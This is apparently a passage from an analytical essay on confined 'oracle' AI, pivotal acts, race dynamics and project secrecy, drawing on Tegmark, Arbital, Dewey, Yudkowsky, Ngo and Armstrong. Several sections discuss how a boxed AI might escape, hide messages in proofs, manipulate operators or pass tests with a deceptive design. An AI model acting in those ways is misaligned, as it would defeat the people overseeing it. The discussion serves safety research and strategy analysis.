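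The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* and doubted its starting point. He thought the story relied on a simple, undiscovered method that lets a machine become far more intelligent in general and then learn any particular skill with modest data and hardware. People do not learn this way. Students mostly acquire specific skills and struggle to apply them to even slightly different exam questions. Like Christiano, Hanson thought technology usually improves gradually. The nearest precedent he could find for such a jump was when humans first acquired general abilities to talk, reason and copy one another, and they then took roughly a million years to dominate the planet.

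AI has since become more general than Hanson's comparison with students suggests. The same language model can write software, translate a contract and prove a theorem. But developers reached this point by using enormous amounts of data and computing power over several years, and competitors could see much of what they were doing. That supports Hanson's doubts about a sudden jump from a small base.

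The need for computing power is another problem. Prometheus starts in a single room of machines, and its early earnings mean the team doesn't have to ask the company's finance chief for money. A team building a frontier model today would need a huge data centre before it had earned anything. Once a model exists, running it costs far less than creating it, so the need for computing power is a stronger objection to the takeoff than to the money-making that follows.

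Hanson also pointed out that no other team in the story comes close to matching the Omegas. Their first source of income, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, depended on that lead. The site existed because some jobs were easy for people and hard for machines, a difference that has largely disappeared. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland found that up to 46 per cent of workers on the site were using AI for their tasks. Amazon permanently closed it on 30 September 2026.

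The Omegas profited because their customers paid human prices for work that cost the team less than half as much. If many people had similar tools, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the machine. If fees were only 10 per cent above cost, the team's money would take more than two days to double, compared with eight hours in the story, and with no margin it would not grow.

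A project with a much stronger model could charge more for work that no other AI can do. But remarkable work makes people ask where it came from, which is why the Omegas avoided realistic actors even after Prometheus could produce them. A secret project therefore has to sell work that looks ordinary, which its competitors' AI can probably do well too.

### Ten thousand ideas and two tests

Even a project with plenty of money would have to wait for work in the physical world. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) is about what would limit science if AI were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task a computer can handle. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects the constraints to become choosing questions, getting access to equipment, establishing what the evidence supports, and finding an institution with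 the authority to act.

His example is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce these to 40. The programme selects six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. If the agents had proposed a million compositions, the programme would still have tested only two, though those two might have been better candidates.

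DeBardeleben accepts that more capable AI should also make choosing and checking easier. But he argues that no model has access to a measurement nobody has made, and that legitimate authority has to come from an institution, however good the analysis is.

In Tegmark's story, Prometheus has already worked out the next steps, so the engineers avoid most of the usual trial and error. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) disputes how much a very intelligent machine could work out without new measurements, arguing that it would still have to wait for experiments and see most of its hypotheses fail. This argument comes from the philosophy of science, chiefly Karl Popper's account of how experiments refute theories, and it does not determine how many experiments a better reasoner would need. If a machine needed ten experiments where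 people need a thousand, it would still have to wait for each result, but there would be far fewer of them.

Mathematics and software mostly avoid the problem, because a computer can produce the answer and check it. DeBardeleben cites a public table that lists the largest known network for each of 126 pairs of limits on size and connections. From January to 7 October 2026, contributors replaced records 192 times and changed 80 of the 126 entries. He cautions that the older history is incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI was the cause.

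OpenAI has also done something close to what the early writers imagined. It gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 open mathematical problems and in October published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's paid services. Even though a computer can check many of the proofs, the answers arrived faster than people could deal with them, and DeBardeleben expects review, correction and absorption into the rest of mathematics to become the slow part.

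An oracle's quickest results would therefore probably be proofs and programs, including programs for better AI. A proof suits confinement because a simple checker can verify it without giving it control over anything, but a program is useful only when someone runs it. The Omegas had this problem with their games. Software was the product they could have made and sold fastest, but confinement ruled out most of it.

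### How much time fast thinking saves

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, worked out what happens when some parts of a project speed up and others cannot. Their formula is

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + incompressible time.

They applied it to an imaginary 36-month biomedical project with 24 months of thinking, analysis and writing and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are fixed because they depend on biological processes such as cell growth. The table gives the project's length in months.

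| | Laboratory work at ordinary speed | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking at ordinary speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

A confined oracle speeds up the thinking but not the laboratory work. Unless its owners automate their laboratories by other means, their best case is the bottom left of the table, where the project takes 12.2 months, about three times faster than before. Infinitely fast thinking would save only about another week. If the laboratory work were also very fast, the project would take 3.6 months, three of which are fixed biological time.

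The large acceleration factors are speculative. Hebenstreit and colleagues took them from the upper end of 20 speed-ups reported in 16 publications, which often covered a single task under favourable conditions. They estimated that current AI could make research about twice as fast. They also consulted eight senior biomedical researchers, whose projects had taken an average of 72 months. All seven who rated the design of experiments thought the 100-fold factor was too high, and seven of the eight thought the 25-fold factor for carrying out experiments was too high. One remarked that taking blood samples from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time.

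The estimate might also be too low, because it assumes that researchers keep using their present methods and deliberately leaves out the possibility that simulations will replace many biological experiments. If an oracle could predict most results, or choose the right experiment on the first attempt, less laboratory work would be needed, even without robots. Tegmark's story assumes something like this, but nobody has shown that it works across biology.

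Institutions also add delays. In the studies that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed, average ethics approval times ranged from 50 to 138 days, and journals took 91 to 639 days to publish a submitted paper. A secret project could skip the journals, but it would lose their outside checking. It would still need permission to test a drug on people.

Written instructions may also leave out things that experienced scientists know but have never put into words. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) draws on interviews and design sessions at 12 scientific workplaces, where people used AI mostly for desk work. The barriers to using it at the bench were experiments too important to risk an AI error, cramped or awkward physical settings, and AI's lack of hands-on knowledge. *Airalogy* (2025) gives the simpler example of a laboratory that cannot carry out an experiment, however good the instructions, because it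 has no access to the scanning electron microscope the experiment needs. The Omegas get round both difficulties by hiring experienced people and equipping them well, so they need the income from their films to pay for the chips.

### Could automated factories remove the delay?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that bottlenecks like these would delay rapid growth but not prevent it. He reasons that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, which could build more robots and factories. He used 2017 US government data on purchases among 402 industries to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction time is included.

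He also thinks the jobs machines cannot do would matter less than people expect. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects that someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

But the growth would start slowly, because the necessary robots and factories do not exist yet. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double and electricity generation about four. His calculation assumes no new technology, so a project with superintelligent advice might do better. It also assumes that governments allow the robots and that investors reinvest most of the output.

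An oracle's owners could not easily follow this path while keeping their machine confined. Robots need continuous control, and an AI that provides it acts directly on the world. The owners could ask their oracle to design simpler control programs, much as Prometheus wrote small programs for Mechanical Turk, but they would then have to trust those programs with heavy machinery. The Omegas hesitated to trust Prometheus with even a computer game.

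Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. At the same growth rate, a six-month head start gives about 1.4 times the production, and a two-week head start about 3 per cent more. A project with a two-week lead could not rely on outproducing its rivals, and would need answers it could use against them within days.

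## Whether an oracle could end the danger from rival projects

Even if an oracle's answers arrived in time, the leading project would still need to find a way to use them to end the danger from everyone else's AI. Beating the nearest rival would not be enough, because new projects could keep starting.

As Dewey argued, humanity's chance of survival keeps shrinking until something ends the sequence of projects. If each project carries an independent 5 per cent risk, that chance falls to about 36 per cent after twenty projects and about 8 per cent after fifty. Making projects safer only slows the decline. Halving the risk raises the chance of surviving twenty projects to about 60 per cent, but the chance still falls to about 36 per cent after forty.

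On these figures, even a very dangerous act could be worth attempting. Suppose three projects have finished without disaster and seventeen are still to come. Humanity has about a 42 per cent chance of surviving all seventeen, so an act that prevented those projects would improve the odds even if it had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself. If the risk per project were only 0.5 per cent, humanity would have a 92 per cent chance of surviving without the act, and attempting it would be reckless. Nobody knows which risk estimate is closer to the truth, and a project that wanted to act would have a motive to believe the higher one.

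The total danger depends as much on whether the projects' risks are independent as on how large each risk is. If all twenty projects used essentially the same design, and that design had a 5 per cent chance of being fatal, humanity would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving all of them. The risks from real projects are probably partly correlated, since projects copy one another's methods but take different amounts of care.

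The same reasoning applies to a single oracle. In the slides *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey (2014) warned that an accidental catastrophe becomes likely over many uses of a powerful AI. If each question carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, humanity would have an even chance of getting through about 700 questions. Tegmark's Omegas consult their machine for years. A project with real doubts about its oracle would want to choose a decisive act early and reach it in as few questions as possible.

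### From one safe machine to a safe world

Confining an AI, or "boxing" it, does nothing about the AIs that other people build. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) therefore classes boxing as a "local" solution, one that affects a single AI. It becomes global only with a further step, such as an international agreement that everyone will use it, or the first AI gaining sole power.

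Each of Dewey's four strategies for ending the period of risk can be read as a step of this kind. Under international coordination, states agree to restrict dangerous projects and enforce the agreement. A sovereign AI would prevent catastrophes on its own authority. In an AI-empowered project, people stay in charge and use AI to gain the means to find and stop other dangerous projects. The fourth strategy relies on a decisive advantage from a technology other than AI.

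A project with a private oracle could use it to learn how to detect hidden data centres, say, or how to make an offer that its competitors would accept. But Dewey thought a workable strategy would also have to survive government involvement, since a state might nationalise, regulate or shut down the project before it could act. He also expected many other projects to be unable or unwilling to implement robust safety measures. If the leader only published a safe design, some competitors would not use it, and the danger from them would remain.

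Turchin and his co-authors listed several ways the first AI might end the danger. Its owners could use it as a military instrument, or they could win global influence through commercial success or superhuman skill at negotiation. Negotiation suits an oracle best because an oracle produces text. They thought that if the AI could find terms that left every party better off, nobody would need to take over the world by force. They also considered selling safety tools to other developers. Their main worry about using the first AI to seize power was that the prospect gives everyone a reason to militarise AI.

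Another possibility is to restrict something that every AI project needs, such as computer chips. In 2019 Turchin and colleagues counted around 200 chip factories in the world, each costing billions of dollars, which makes them easier to watch than programmers or ideas. They doubted that closing the factories would be enough, since the world might already have enough computers to build a dangerous AI. They also thought such restrictions would first need global coordination. An oracle might design a good inspection scheme, but somebody would still have to persuade or force governments to accept it.

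In the 2014 slides, Dewey called working out and enacting a complete solution "probably too hard" because people lacked the necessary information. He suggested improving future decision-makers' knowledge of the risks, ability to coordinate and technical understanding of safety.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. It calls this a "guarded" definition, meaning that people should resist stretching it, because almost any worthwhile project has some indirect connection to the fate of the world. For example, a paper on unemployment among lorry drivers might affect economic growth, which might affect relations between countries, which might affect an AI arms race. The definition excludes contributions like this, which add to a large pool of other efforts.

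Arbital uses a deck of cards to illustrate what counts as pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and AI research means drawing cards until an ace appears. A card that permanently stopped the drawing would be pivotal, as would one that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent, even though the drawing would continue. A card that slowed the drawing by 1 per cent, or raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, would not be pivotal, although the extra chance of a red ace would be highly desirable.

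The table sets some of Arbital's examples beside the part of each that an oracle could deliver as text.

| Achievement | Arbital's classification | What an oracle could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences | Pivotal | A plan that others must enforce |
| Copying human minds into computers and running them very fast | Pivotal | Designs for the equipment |
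| Making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive | Pivotal | Research that still needs trials |
| A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline | Advice on negotiation and monitoring |
| Curing cancer | Not pivotal | Candidate drugs that still need trials |
| Making a billion dollars on the stock market | Not pivotal | Predictions that people trade on |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Not pivotal | The whole proof |

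The proof is the only achievement in the table that an oracle could complete by itself. Everything that Arbital counts as pivotal would also need laboratories, factories or governments, and would face the delays of such work.

In Arbital's example of an act that might succeed, a genie uploads the minds of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each of them about 380 years to think in two calendar weeks. They might still fail to work out how to make AI safe, but Arbital counts the uploading as pivotal because it replaces a hurried race with centuries of careful research that nobody could otherwise have done. An oracle could design the scanner, but people would have to build it and get it working before the two weeks could begin.

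Delay alone does not meet the definition of a pivotal act. The LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to using the term for anything that holds up advanced AI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that delay can qualify if someone has a plan for using it. If a second plan would succeed provided humanity survived six more years, an act that secured those years would be enough. A project that used its oracle only to slow its rivals would also need such a plan.

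### An oracle that can only confirm theorems

Arbital also discusses an oracle that is nearly the most restricted anyone could build. Two characters, Alice and Bob, keep finding ways an untrusted oracle might escape its box, and they tighten the restrictions each time. They end with a machine that works only in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

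People choose a theorem in advance, and the oracle looks for a formal proof. A simple program checks every step and then destroys the proof, so the operators learn only that a valid one exists. They never read anything the oracle writes, which leaves it almost no opportunity to persuade them of anything or smuggle out a dangerous program. If no proof arrives, they learn very little, because the statement might be unprovable, the oracle might have failed, or it might have withheld the proof.

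Alice and Bob find no obvious way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. Better mathematics could help researchers make AI safer, but it would be one contribution among many. According to Arbital, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works, would treat this kind of oracle as a high research priority if someone thought of a use that changed the situation.

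The restriction is somewhat looser than it looks. Some encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Each binary digit of the smaller factor is either 0 or 1, and the correct value can be formally proved. If the large number has 2,048 binary digits, the smaller factor has at most 1,024. The operators could submit two theorems for each digit, one stating that it is 0 and the other that it is 1. If the oracle could factor the number, they could reconstruct the factor from the theorems it proved. They would then have a valuable secret without having read any proofs. But even if they could read a rival's messages, the rival would still have its own computers, staff and AI, and could change its encryption.

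An oracle's strategic value increases as its operators loosen the limits on what it can tell them. If they kept the proofs, mathematicians could learn new methods from them, but a long proof also gives the oracle room to hide a message. Blueprints might change the balance between projects, but they could contain details that no engineer could fully check. A plan for stopping every rival would be more useful still, but it would be the hardest answer to check, because the operators could test it properly only by carrying it out.

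Researchers have tried to make this trade-off less severe by changing the oracle's incentives. In one proposal, the oracle chooses each answer as if nobody will read it, because its score depends only on occasions when a device erases the answer unread and its designers then compare the answer with what happened. Such an oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, but it predicts a world that never received its advice. It is therefore better suited to forecasting next year's harvest than to producing a plan that works only if someone follows it. In another proposal, the oracle can send only a small amount of information, such as by choosing from a list of answers that people wrote beforehand. Such a list helps only if somebody has already thought of the right answer.

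### The proofs of November 2026

Arbital's claim about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is no longer hypothetical, because an AI-assisted proof settled the conjecture in November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The determinant can be calculated with a modest number of additions and multiplications, and the proofs establish that the permanent cannot. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

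These results come close to what the restricted oracle would produce, except that people can read the proofs. They support Arbital's classification, because the same companies are still competing to build more powerful AI after two major mathematical questions were answered. Both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, so the result could hardly have given either one power over the other.

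The proofs confirm that two particular theorems were not pivotal, but they don't rule out that another could be. Mathematicians chose these problems for their intellectual importance, and nobody expected a solution to stop a rival. A more useful theorem might state that a particular AI design will never act against its users' interests. An oracle could in principle prove it, and a simple program could check the proof. But someone would first have to define "against its users' interests" in the language of set theory, and nobody knows how to do that. If the definition were wrong, the proof would still pass the check and falsely reassure people.

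The proofs are also relevant to a September 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, about how dangerous a mathematical AI would have to be. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. He said that if proving theorems could somehow save the world, research on such an AI would take priority over everything else. He imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. In that case, he said, a system with a vast memory for shallow patterns and a very deep search might be enough, though he was not sure it would work.

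Five years later, AI can produce proofs of roughly the kind he had in mind, but there is still no way to exchange a proof for safety, as there was in the bargain with the aliens. Ngo's expectation that AI could go far beyond people in mathematics without first causing a disaster also looks more plausible than it did in 2021. His suggestion that such an AI might have few goals of its own has been tested less, because the leading companies build general models that also write software and carry out long tasks. Their success in mathematics does not show how a system with only mathematical ability would behave.

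### Asking the oracle how to build a safe AI

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong and his co-authors, raises the possibility of using an oracle more directly, by asking it to help solve the problem of safe AI itself, ideally by producing a design that people could check. The oracle would then be needed only until its owners built the safe system it described, which could do things that a confined machine cannot.

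Asking an oracle for an AI design is attractive because an answer is often easier to check than to find, as with the factors of a large number. But an AI design is much harder to check than a multiplication. Engineers can test how a system behaves in situations they have thought of, and a deceptive design would be built to pass those tests. Even a sound design would be a local solution, in Turchin and his co-authors' sense, until other projects adopted it or could no longer build anything else.

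In the 2021 conversation, Ngo proposed a similar pivotal act, which was to use AI to make progress on safety faster than people can. He thought systems trained mainly to predict and understand the world might lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals, so asking questions of a machine noticeably above human level might be fairly safe. He pointed out that people evolved to compete for status and survival and hardly at all to do science, so an AI might equal Einstein in physics long before it was equally good at seizing power. He regarded GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, as some evidence for this view, because it could do various reasoning tasks while showing little sign of having goals.

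Yudkowsky disagreed about which questions are safe. He replied that any output people act on affects the world, whether or not the machine's designers call the task intellectual. He thought designing a safe AI would require the machine to think hard about AI programs and human psychology, the two subjects most useful to a machine trying to escape or manipulate its operators. He preferred to ask for a difficult piece of engineering, which he considered less dangerous, though still lethally so. He expected the first workable approach to consist almost entirely of keeping the machine from thinking about subjects it did not need.

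He also doubted that anyone could separate scientific ability from the ability to gain power. He argued that nobody can build a system that is excellent at driving red cars but cannot drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. The growth of general-purpose models since 2021 supports his view that abilities spread widely from one task to another. Ngo's case depends more on whether a machine that could plan a takeover would want one, which the growth of these models does not settle.

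He conceded that an AI of modest intelligence, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world if Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. They therefore disagree partly about how intelligent such an AI can be before it becomes dangerous, and a project with an oracle would have to guess how close it was to that level each time it made the oracle more capable.

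### Yudkowsky's case against weak acts

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning an act weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop every dangerous project. He thought this was why nobody had found one.

In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have dangerous AI for between three months and two years before too many others had it too. Someone would have to use that time to prevent the others from causing a disaster. He reasoned that if people could do this with their own abilities, they could do it today, and apparently they cannot. They would therefore need an AI that can do things people could not work out for themselves. Such an AI would be too capable to be safe just by being weak, so its builders would have to make it safe in some other way.

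To show how powerful the act would have to be, he gave the example of disabling every specialised AI chip in the world. He did not favour this act, because the machines carrying it out would have to cope with the full complexity of the outside world, which would make it unnecessarily difficult to do safely. He had a different act in mind, which he did not name, and he thought that it too was far outside what politicians would consider.

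The argument is a strong reason to doubt that a very limited oracle will be enough. Its weakest step is the claim that people could already do anything that does not require superhuman help. Some acts are impossible today for political reasons, and politics can change within months. A treaty that no government would sign this year might pass easily after an accident that killed thousands of people, and an oracle with modest abilities could help to draft and verify it. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that the accident might come too late or fail to persuade everyone. That is a judgement about how governments respond to danger, and a theory of intelligence gives little guidance on it.

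MIRI (2017) described a less dramatic version of this strategy in a fundraising appeal. Reasoning backwards from a good future, it argued that humanity would need a stable period to think carefully and avoid locking in its mistakes. Before that, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", when new AI projects could cause a catastrophe. MIRI suggested doing this with a "minimal aligned AGI", a generally capable AI with only the abilities needed to end that period.

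Some readers took this for a proposal to do as little safety work as possible and then switch the machine on. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrected them: "minimal" referred to the system's abilities, not to the effort spent on making it safe. The list of steps was also not MIRI's own plan. It described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and MIRI was trying to help future developers choose safer designs, not to build the AI itself. (It later kept its research closed by default, as an employee explained in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025).)

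The minimal system that MIRI hoped someone would build was one with limited abilities. A machine that can design one device and knows little about people, politics or computer security would be close to the minimum. An oracle has no means of acting, but one that could advise its owners on rivals, markets and elections would still need to understand nearly everything. The more useful an oracle is as a general strategic asset, the further it is from MIRI's minimal system.

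### One act or many small ones

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, accepted in 2022 that the world might need a pivotal outcome but objected to a single project planning to bring it about. He argued that an AI company that intended to shut down its competitors by force would frighten them and their governments, making cooperation harder well before the company could act. This practical objection is separate from the question of whether a few people have the right to decide for everyone. Critch favoured a "pivotal process" spread across many institutions and states, which could change the world piece by piece.

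One of his examples was a kind of immune system against dangerous AI. The internet would become much more secure, and a shared network of devices could shut down equipment that appeared to be running AI out of human control. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded gentler than his own example only because it left out the unpleasant parts. He asked who would control the devices, who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he had chosen a blunt example so that people would see how frightening any adequate act would be.

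Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI with Yudkowsky, expected the most careful projects to be slower than the others already, and sharing decisions among many institutions to slow them further. He also distinguished an action that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators restricted testing, which prevented some harm from faulty tests, but the lack of tests did far more damage. A project that refused to act alone might likewise cause no harm itself but allow a catastrophe it could have prevented.

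Another critic, commenting on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, thought the idea of a pivotal act pushed people towards heroic gestures. A team of firefighters can sometimes save a nuclear power station, but most of its safety comes from layers of ordinary precautions that stop one failure from leading to the next. The critic also expected that as AI became more powerful, developers would have commercial reasons to make it do what people want. Such precautions and incentives might change the outcome without any single event that looked important at the time. Bensinger answered that a general rule about complex systems is no help if AI is an exception. The post's author was less certain, but still thought that many helpful-sounding plans would not get humanity out of danger even if people carried out all of them.

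Dewey's formula makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose the first project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and each later project is half as risky as the one before. The total risk then levels off, and humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving any number of projects without a pivotal act. If the risk falls by only a tenth each time, the chance is about 60 per cent. If it never falls, the chance of survival keeps falling towards zero with every project, whatever small improvements people make elsewhere. Critch's approach therefore works only if safety spreads quickly from one project to the next, while Yudkowsky expected that some projects would ignore safety and that a single failure could kill everyone. Developers share some safety methods, but nobody has a good measurement of how quickly the risk is falling, or whether it is falling at all as systems become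 more powerful.

An oracle could contribute to a shared process by forecasting accidents, designing inspections or finding flaws in a treaty. Its answers would be most useful if other projects and governments could also read, check and use them. A leader that shared them would give up much of its private advantage. A leader that planned to stop its rivals alone would have to hide that plan as well as the oracle, because any government that found out would have a reason to sabotage the project first.

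## Why the project was expected to stay secret

Besides its plan to stop its rivals, a project with a private oracle might try to hide its own existence, how close it is to superintelligence, how its system works, and what the oracle has told it. Each needs different precautions, and a project can keep one secret while revealing another. For example, a company might announce a new model and publish its test scores but keep the program itself secret.

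| What the project hides | Mainly from whom | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Its existence | Everyone outside | Recruitment, electricity use, large orders for computers |
| How close it is | Governments and rivals | Products, test results, talkative staff |
| How its system works | Imitators | Publications, departing staff, theft |
| The oracle's answers | Anyone who could block the plan | The actions that follow from them |

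Confining the oracle makes the project easier to hide, because a machine with no internet connection leaves no traces online. But people have to carry out its answers, and each answer brings in more people who might wonder where the idea came from. Tegmark's Omega Team needs front companies and imaginary colleagues to explain its inventions.

### Rivals, governments and imitators

*Thinking inside the box* gives the most direct reason for secrecy. Armstrong and his co-authors expected outsiders to attack an oracle AI (OAI) project, or to race to build their own, "unless the OAI is entirely secret". That is a high standard, because a believable rumour could be enough to make a rival speed up its own work and start the race that the project hoped to avoid.

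In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also expected a government to nationalise any project on its territory that it thought was close to a takeoff. A powerful state might try to acquire a foreign project by spying, theft, bribery, threats or conquest. If it failed, it might destroy the project, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. These dangers depend on what governments believe about a project's progress, since a state has little reason to seize a company that seems to be decades from success.

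Bostrom's later paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers how different kinds of openness would affect the chance of nationalisation. Openness about capabilities might raise it, because a government could see when and where to step in. Openness about science and code might lower it, because groups in many countries could then do similar work, and no single government could take it all over. A project that feared only its own government would therefore hide its progress and publish its methods, but one that also wanted to stay ahead would have to keep its methods secret too, because publishing them would help rivals catch up.

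Visible success also attracts imitators, even if they learn nothing about how the leader achieved it. Until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, other governments considering an atomic bomb could not be sure that one would work. A project that revealed a superintelligent oracle would likewise remove its rivals' doubts about whether to spend money on building one.

When a project hopes to lead alone, people who dislike the idea can start a competing project. Yudkowsky (*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, 2022) gives a one-sided account that illustrates this difficulty. In the document, written in 2017, he said he understood that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had been trying to build a long lead. He thought Elon Musk ruined this by starting a fashion for openness and an arms race. Musk had helped to found OpenAI in 2015. As Bostrom quotes him, he wanted as many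 people as possible to have AI so that no small group could have an AI "superpower".

### Keeping methods from careless builders

A project might also keep its methods secret to protect the rest of the world. Yudkowsky listed six things a responsible project would need, and two concern secrecy. One is "research closure", the ability to keep discoveries inside a trusted group. The other is operational security strong enough to stop spies from stealing the program.

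He expected such a project to spend at least a year with an AI that was not yet safe enough to use for stopping other projects, but that could destroy the world if anyone removed the safeguards and ran it at full power. If the AI leaked to several governments or commercial spies during that year, at least one would probably use it carelessly, partly out of fear of the others.

He worried almost as much about leaked ideas. He guessed that someone who had the key ideas and ignored safety could build a dangerous version with a tenth of the labour. If the work divided evenly, a rival with a quarter of the careful project's staff could then finish in 40 per cent of the time the careful project would need. The one-tenth figure is a guess, but copying would plausibly take less labour because a copier can skip the failed experiments and the safety work.

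He considered security adequate only if the AI ran in a guarded server room with no outside connection, all staff passed the kind of screening that governments use, and even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the program unnoticed. Military protection would be stronger, but he doubted that a project could get it without coming under the control of people he did not trust. He also warned that when a tightly closed project merges with a looser one, the merged project is only as closed as the looser one.

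MIRI applied a milder version of this reasoning to its own research. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was not building an AI itself, so the secrecy covered methods and ideas.

MIRI explained that it could not tell in advance whether its own insights would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result, so that users know how large the rounding errors could be. It does not make computers faster, so its inventors could safely share it. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering methods that can. Because of this uncertainty, MIRI favoured delay, possibly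 for a very long time.

MIRI also had reasons for secrecy besides preventing dangerous leaks. Researchers said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they did not have to consider the consequences of an idea before mentioning it to a colleague. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time. MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and it described these drawbacks as substantial.

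By 2022 MIRI had begun to share more of its thinking. Rob Bensinger, who published Yudkowsky's document, wrote in the comments on *Six Dimensions* that the organisation had become less confident about the best way forward and saw more value in candid discussion. He added that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another senior researcher, felt that their past alignment research had failed. Readers of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* later welcomed a further shift towards policy and public outreach. MIRI had a clear reason to keep its research private while it hoped to make a breakthrough, but much less reason once its leaders thought that only slower progress by everyone could help.

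### A mathematical model of the race

Whether secrecy makes a race safer depends on how rivals' knowledge of one another affects their behavior. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this effect.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to *μ*. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

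A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which gives the follower an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore gains by overtaking if

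*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*).

This simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*, so the leader can keep its safety no higher than *D*/*e* without losing the race. (If *D*/*e* is more than 1, it can choose complete safety.)

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit on the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At that level, the follower expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or holds back. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would overtake, because it would expect 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from holding back. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, wins, and has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit for any number of teams, using the gap between the best two.

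The leader could be safer if it were further ahead or if the teams disliked each other less. A gap of 0.5 would allow complete safety at the same level of enmity. Halving the enmity without changing the gap would raise the safety level from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Three levels of information

The paper compares this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and another in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The formulas give the winner's safety level, which cannot exceed 1.

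| What the teams know | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's | gap between the best two, divided by *e* |

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. These are the results for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Nobody's known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
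|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
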